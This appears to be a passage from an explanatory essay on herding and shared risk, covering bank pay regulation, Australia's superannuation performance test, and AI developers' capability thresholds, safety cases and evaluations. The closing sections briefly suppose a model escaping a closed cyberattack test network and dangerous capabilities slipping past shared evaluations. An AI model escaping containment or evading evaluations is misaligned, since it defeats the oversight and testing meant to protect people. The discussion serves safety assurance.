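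The proposal makes hidden tail risk less attractive but does little about the fear of falling behind. A manager who earns $1 million a year and has built up a $1 million stake would lose an average of $6,000 a year from that stake by using the earlier strategy with a 5% yearly chance of disaster. If everyone else uses the strategy, a manager who abstains has an 86% chance of being dismissed within three years. Even if dismissal costs only one year's pay, a manager who doesn't mind risk would need a stake of about $48 million for abstaining to be worthwhile.

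Rajan did not think that giving managers a stake in what they run would cure the problem. A stake can't deter people from a risk they don't believe they are taking. The managers of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998, had large stakes in the fund, and many bank chief executives had large stakes in their banks in 2008.

Regulators sought to lengthen managers' horizons differently, by making banks hold back part of each bonus for several years (deferral), with the option of cancelling it before payment (malus) or demanding it back afterwards (clawback). *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) gives the British rules as an example, with deferral for at least three to seven years and clawback for seven to ten. At Barclays alone, the rules covered 1,746 people.

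Britain has since shortened the minimum deferral period for bankers' bonuses, partly to help its banks compete for staff. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) cut it from seven years to four for the most senior managers. On a bonus of £1 million, the amount a bank must hold back fell from £600,000 to £468,000. The regulators had found that 70% of the bad outcomes of risk-taking in recent years came to light within four years, but fewer than half within three.

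The other 30% came to light later, and recent years did not include a crisis like that of 2008. The strategy in the example has an 81% chance of going four years without a disaster, in which case the manager collects the whole bonus. The bank can still claw back bonuses it has already paid, but the manager may have spent the money.

Some evidence suggests that the pay rules helped. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, compared British banks with other British firms after Britain introduced a pay code in 2010. Systemic risk rose in both groups but rose less among the banks. Banks also faced tougher capital rules in those years, so the pay code may not explain the whole difference. More bank chief executives also left without being forced out, presumably an unintended effect.

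Bonus caps and malus may work less well on people whose pay depends on beating their peers. *Does bonus cap curb risk taking?* (Harris, Tanaka and Soane, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment with 253 participants. Both restrictions reduced risk-taking when the bonus depended only on a participant's own results. When it depended on results relative to others', participants took more risk and the restrictions were much less effective. Participants took less risk if they could get a bonus only when their team avoided a loss. Under that condition a shared loss removes the bonus, whereas an evaluator who looks only at relative results would ignore the loss.

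### How shareholders undo pay rules

A banker may take too much risk because the shareholders want it. Shareholders who expect the government to rescue the bank gain from gambles that are bad for society, and they write the pay contracts. A rule that defers bankers' pay doesn't change the shareholders' motive, and Hoffmann and colleagues show that it can even backfire.

Requiring banks to defer pay makes it more expensive for shareholders to motivate either prudence or gambling, so the effect on risk depends on which cost rises more. Suppose it costs a bank 10 to motivate a banker to be prudent and 8 to motivate a gamble. If deferral raises these costs to 13 and 9, the bank saves 4 by encouraging the gamble, up from 2. In Hoffmann and colleagues' model, moderate deferral reliably reduces risk only for bankers with attractive job offers elsewhere, and very long deferral always backfires. They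 would rather make banks rely more on shareholders' money, so that shareholders lose more when a gamble fails.

Albuquerque and colleagues found that shareholders can also undo the effect on copying of a cap on incentive pay. In their model, the share of money that goes into the common project depends on b ÷ a, where a is the weight of the firm's own return in the chief executive's pay and b is the weight of the rival's. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.85, and a regulator caps a at 0.5. Shareholders then cut b to 0.425, which again makes the executive's pay as steady as possible for the given a. The ratio is still 0.85, so with the figures used earlier both firms still put about 81% of their money in the common project. The only change in conduct is that the executives work less hard.

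If the firms can borrow, the cap can increase systemic risk. An executive with a smaller share in the results can tolerate a larger investment, and borrows to make it. The proof covers only cases in which the common project's returns at the two firms are weakly correlated. A cap on total pay has similar effects. Limiting b works better, at least without borrowing, because it reduces the executive's reason to match the rival. A limit on borrowing also reduces systemic risk, but it doesn't change how the firms divide their money between the two projects.

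Banks adjusted to the European Union's bonus cap, which from 2014 limited bonuses to 100% of fixed pay, or 200% with shareholders' approval. According to Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka (2023), in *Does the bonus cap work?*, when a British banker's bonus came close to the 200% limit, fixed pay grew faster and the bonus more slowly, so total pay grew about as fast as other bankers'. Only about 4% of the bankers who got bonuses were that close to the limit. Nobody had clearly shown that the cap reduced excessive risk, but the data make such an effect hard to detect.

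Britain removed the cap on bankers' bonuses in October 2023, while the European Union kept it. David De Angelis and colleagues compared British and European banks in *How Removing Limits on Bankers’ Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). Top managers' pay at British banks rose by about 17% relative to European banks. British banks also borrowed more, and their shares became more sensitive to the overall market. Neither tail risk nor bank-specific risk increased significantly.

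The increase was therefore in risks that banks share with the rest of the market. This fits poorly with Albuquerque and colleagues' model with borrowing, in which removing a cap should reduce borrowing. But the real cap limited the ratio of bonus to fixed pay, and they say the effect of such a rule is hard to derive. It is also too soon to conclude much about tail risk.

### Charging for shared exposure

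A regulator could instead leave pay alone and charge firms for the extra damage they do by joining a common risk. In the earlier example, each of five firms has a 2% chance of failing. If one failure does $10 billion of damage, and damage rises with the square of the number of failures, then expected damage rises by about $0.4 billion a year when one firm adopts the same risk as one other, and by about $1.6 billion when the fifth firm joins the other four. The right charge therefore rises with the number of firms already sharing the risk, even though shared blame makes joining safer for each manager.

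For banks, the charge would probably be a higher capital requirement, which makes shareholders bear more of any loss. International rules already require the most important banks to hold extra capital equal to between 1 and 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets. This surcharge depends on a bank's size, complexity, international business and links to other firms, and on how hard the bank would be to replace. It does not directly depend on how closely the bank's investments resemble those of other banks, so a small bank that copies everyone else faces no surcharge.

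The resemblance is hard to measure before a crisis. Regulators can estimate it from how share prices move together on bad days, but if the common trigger occurs once in fifty years, there is a 67% chance that twenty years of data won't include it. Prices also reflect only the dangers investors have noticed. In 2006 hardly anyone thought that the banks' AAA-rated mortgage securities were dangerous, so a charge based on prices would probably have been low.

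Supervisors could look at banks' holdings directly or calculate how all the banks would fare in the same hypothetical shock, but they would still have to choose the right shock. Rajan warned in 2005 that capital rules worked relatively badly against tail risks and might therefore encourage banks to take more of them. Similarly, a charge on a published list of exposures could lead banks to move together into exposures the list left out.

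### Judging people by how accurate they were

Evaluators could also stop judging experts against their peers. In Todesco's *Why Pundits Can Be Unreliable*, Salvatore Nunnari draws this lesson from the experiment with coloured balls and recommends judging experts by how accurate their statements turn out to be, not by the statements themselves.

Whether rewarding accuracy encourages honest reports depends on what the evaluator asks for. In the experiment, a reporter who had seen an orange shell was sometimes still more likely to be right by saying blue, so a reward for naming the correct colour would have encouraged misreporting. An evaluator can avoid this by asking for a probability and setting the penalty to the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster then expects the smallest penalty from reporting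 an honest estimate.

Scoring forecasts by squared error works well for frequent events but poorly for rare ones. Suppose the chance of a banking crisis is 2% a year. A forecaster who says so has an expected penalty of 0.0196 a year, and one who says that a crisis is impossible has an expected penalty of 0.02. There is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without a crisis, in which case the complacent forecaster will have the better record.

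### Australia's test for pension funds

Australia began comparing retirement funds with market indexes instead of with their peers, and gave its regulator the power to punish funds that fell behind. The country's compulsory retirement savings system, known as superannuation, is worth about 4 trillion Australian dollars. A 2018 government inquiry had found that fees were high and that many savers were stuck in funds that did badly year after year.

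The performance test, which began in 2021, calculates what each fund would have earned by holding market indexes in the proportions of its target asset mix. A product fails if its return after fees, typically measured over ten years, is more than 0.5 percentage points a year below this benchmark, according to Morningstar's *2025 Your Future, Your Super performance test results*. The fund must then tell its members. After a second consecutive failure, it cannot accept new members until its performance improves, according to the Grattan Institute's *Submission to the Treasury review of the YFYS performance test* (2024).

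The penalty gives funds a reason to limit tracking error, the typical size of the yearly gap between a fund's return and its benchmark's. The table shows the approximate chance of failing a ten-year test if the gaps follow a normal distribution and are unrelated from year to year.

| Tracking error, percentage points | Fund that matches the benchmark on average | Fund that beats it by 0.3 points a year on average |
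|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| 1 | 6% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 21% | 10% |

A manager who can earn members an extra 0.3 percentage points a year, but only with a tracking error of 2 percentage points, has a 10% chance of failing the test. A manager who adds nothing and stays close to the index is almost certain to pass. The Conexus Institute (2023) argued that trustees are rational to make passing extremely likely, because the consequences of failing are so severe.

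Funds say they behave this way. *Strengthening the Superannuation Performance Test* (2026), by the industry association ASFA, reports general agreement that the test changes how funds allocate assets and manage risk. A fund sets a budget for tracking error, and one with a smaller lead over its benchmark can tolerate less. The ratings firm Lonsec saw less willingness to move money between assets as conditions changed. These reports come from an industry with an interest in looser rules, and they don't measure how much closer portfolios have moved to the benchmark. But Allens' *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) describes a Treasury paper that also names benchmark hugging as an unintended effect.

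Staying close to an index may help savers whose fund was expensive and badly run. The Australian Treasury (2024) and the Grattan Institute both say the test has improved members' results. The danger is that funds now share the benchmark's weaknesses. In *Herding, currency emerge as systemic risk to super investors*, Dan Farmer, the chief investment officer of MLC Super, warns of a risk to the whole system if everyone follows the same benchmark.

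The benchmark also doesn't assess one of a fund's biggest decisions, its target mix of assets, because it is built from that mix. A fund that puts 90% of its money in shares is compared with share indexes, so a fall in the stock market lowers the benchmark along with the fund. If every fund held too many shares, they could all lose heavily and still pass the test, just as they could if they were compared with their peers.

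One of the changes the government proposed in May 2026 would replace the current benchmark with a risk-adjusted reference portfolio, according to MinterEllison's *Proposed changes to the Superannuation Performance Test* (2026). This could expose funds that take too much risk, and might give funds more freedom in how they invest, but it could also draw them all towards the reference portfolio.

### Fixed thresholds and safety cases

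A competitor clause ties an AI developer's safeguards to those of its rivals, while a fixed threshold depends only on what the developer's own model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before releasing a model with "High" capability, and to have safeguards in place during development if a model reaches "Critical" capability.

However, a company can change its own threshold by rewriting its policy, and Anthropic and OpenAI both began rewriting theirs in 2026. A legal threshold is harder to abandon. It also binds competitors, so a careful company loses less by observing it. This may be one reason OpenAI supports mandatory national rules based on what models can do.

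Somebody still has to decide when a developer has reduced a risk "sufficiently", and the easiest test is whether it has done as much as its rivals. A safety case, of the kind OpenAI introduced in 2026, is meant to provide a better test. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use.

Suppose a developer wants to test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. The main claim might be that the model won't harm any real organisation during the test, which could rest on the claims that the model has no route to the internet and that staff would notice and stop an escape. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as a recent attempt to reach the internet from inside the test network. A reviewer then looks for the weakest claim. The developer could not cite three other developers' use of the same testing company as evidence that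 its network is closed.

A good safety case makes hidden risk easier to see, which reduces the need to compare developers with one another. But the developer usually writes it, and can leave out a danger or choose favourable evidence. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of the company's own leaders reviews safeguards and makes recommendations, which top management can reject. A board committee provides oversight. Outside assessors have less reason to please management, provided they can see enough and publish what they find. Developers could also copy one another's safety cases, borrowing arguments without checking that they apply.

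### One rule without one test

Common rules can reduce the pressure to match a careless rival, but they can also make every developer depend on the same test. Suppose five developers each have a model with a dangerous capability, and they all use a test that has a 10% chance of missing it. If the test always misses the capability in all five models when it misses it in one, all five wrongly pass 10% of the time.

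If each developer uses a different test, and the tests' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five wrongly pass falls to 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one wrongly passes rises to 41%. Using different tests therefore helps if the danger is many developers failing together, but makes matters worse if a single dangerous model is enough to cause disaster.

Requiring every model to pass the same two tests is better in the second case and still improves on a single test in the first. If the tests' mistakes are unrelated, a dangerous model passes both only 1% of the time. A law could therefore set one threshold for everyone and require evidence from two testers. The second tester would add little if it used the same questions or ran its tests on the same network. Anything METR tends to overlook, for example, could go unnoticed at both Anthropic and OpenAI unless another assessor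 examines the same risk differently.
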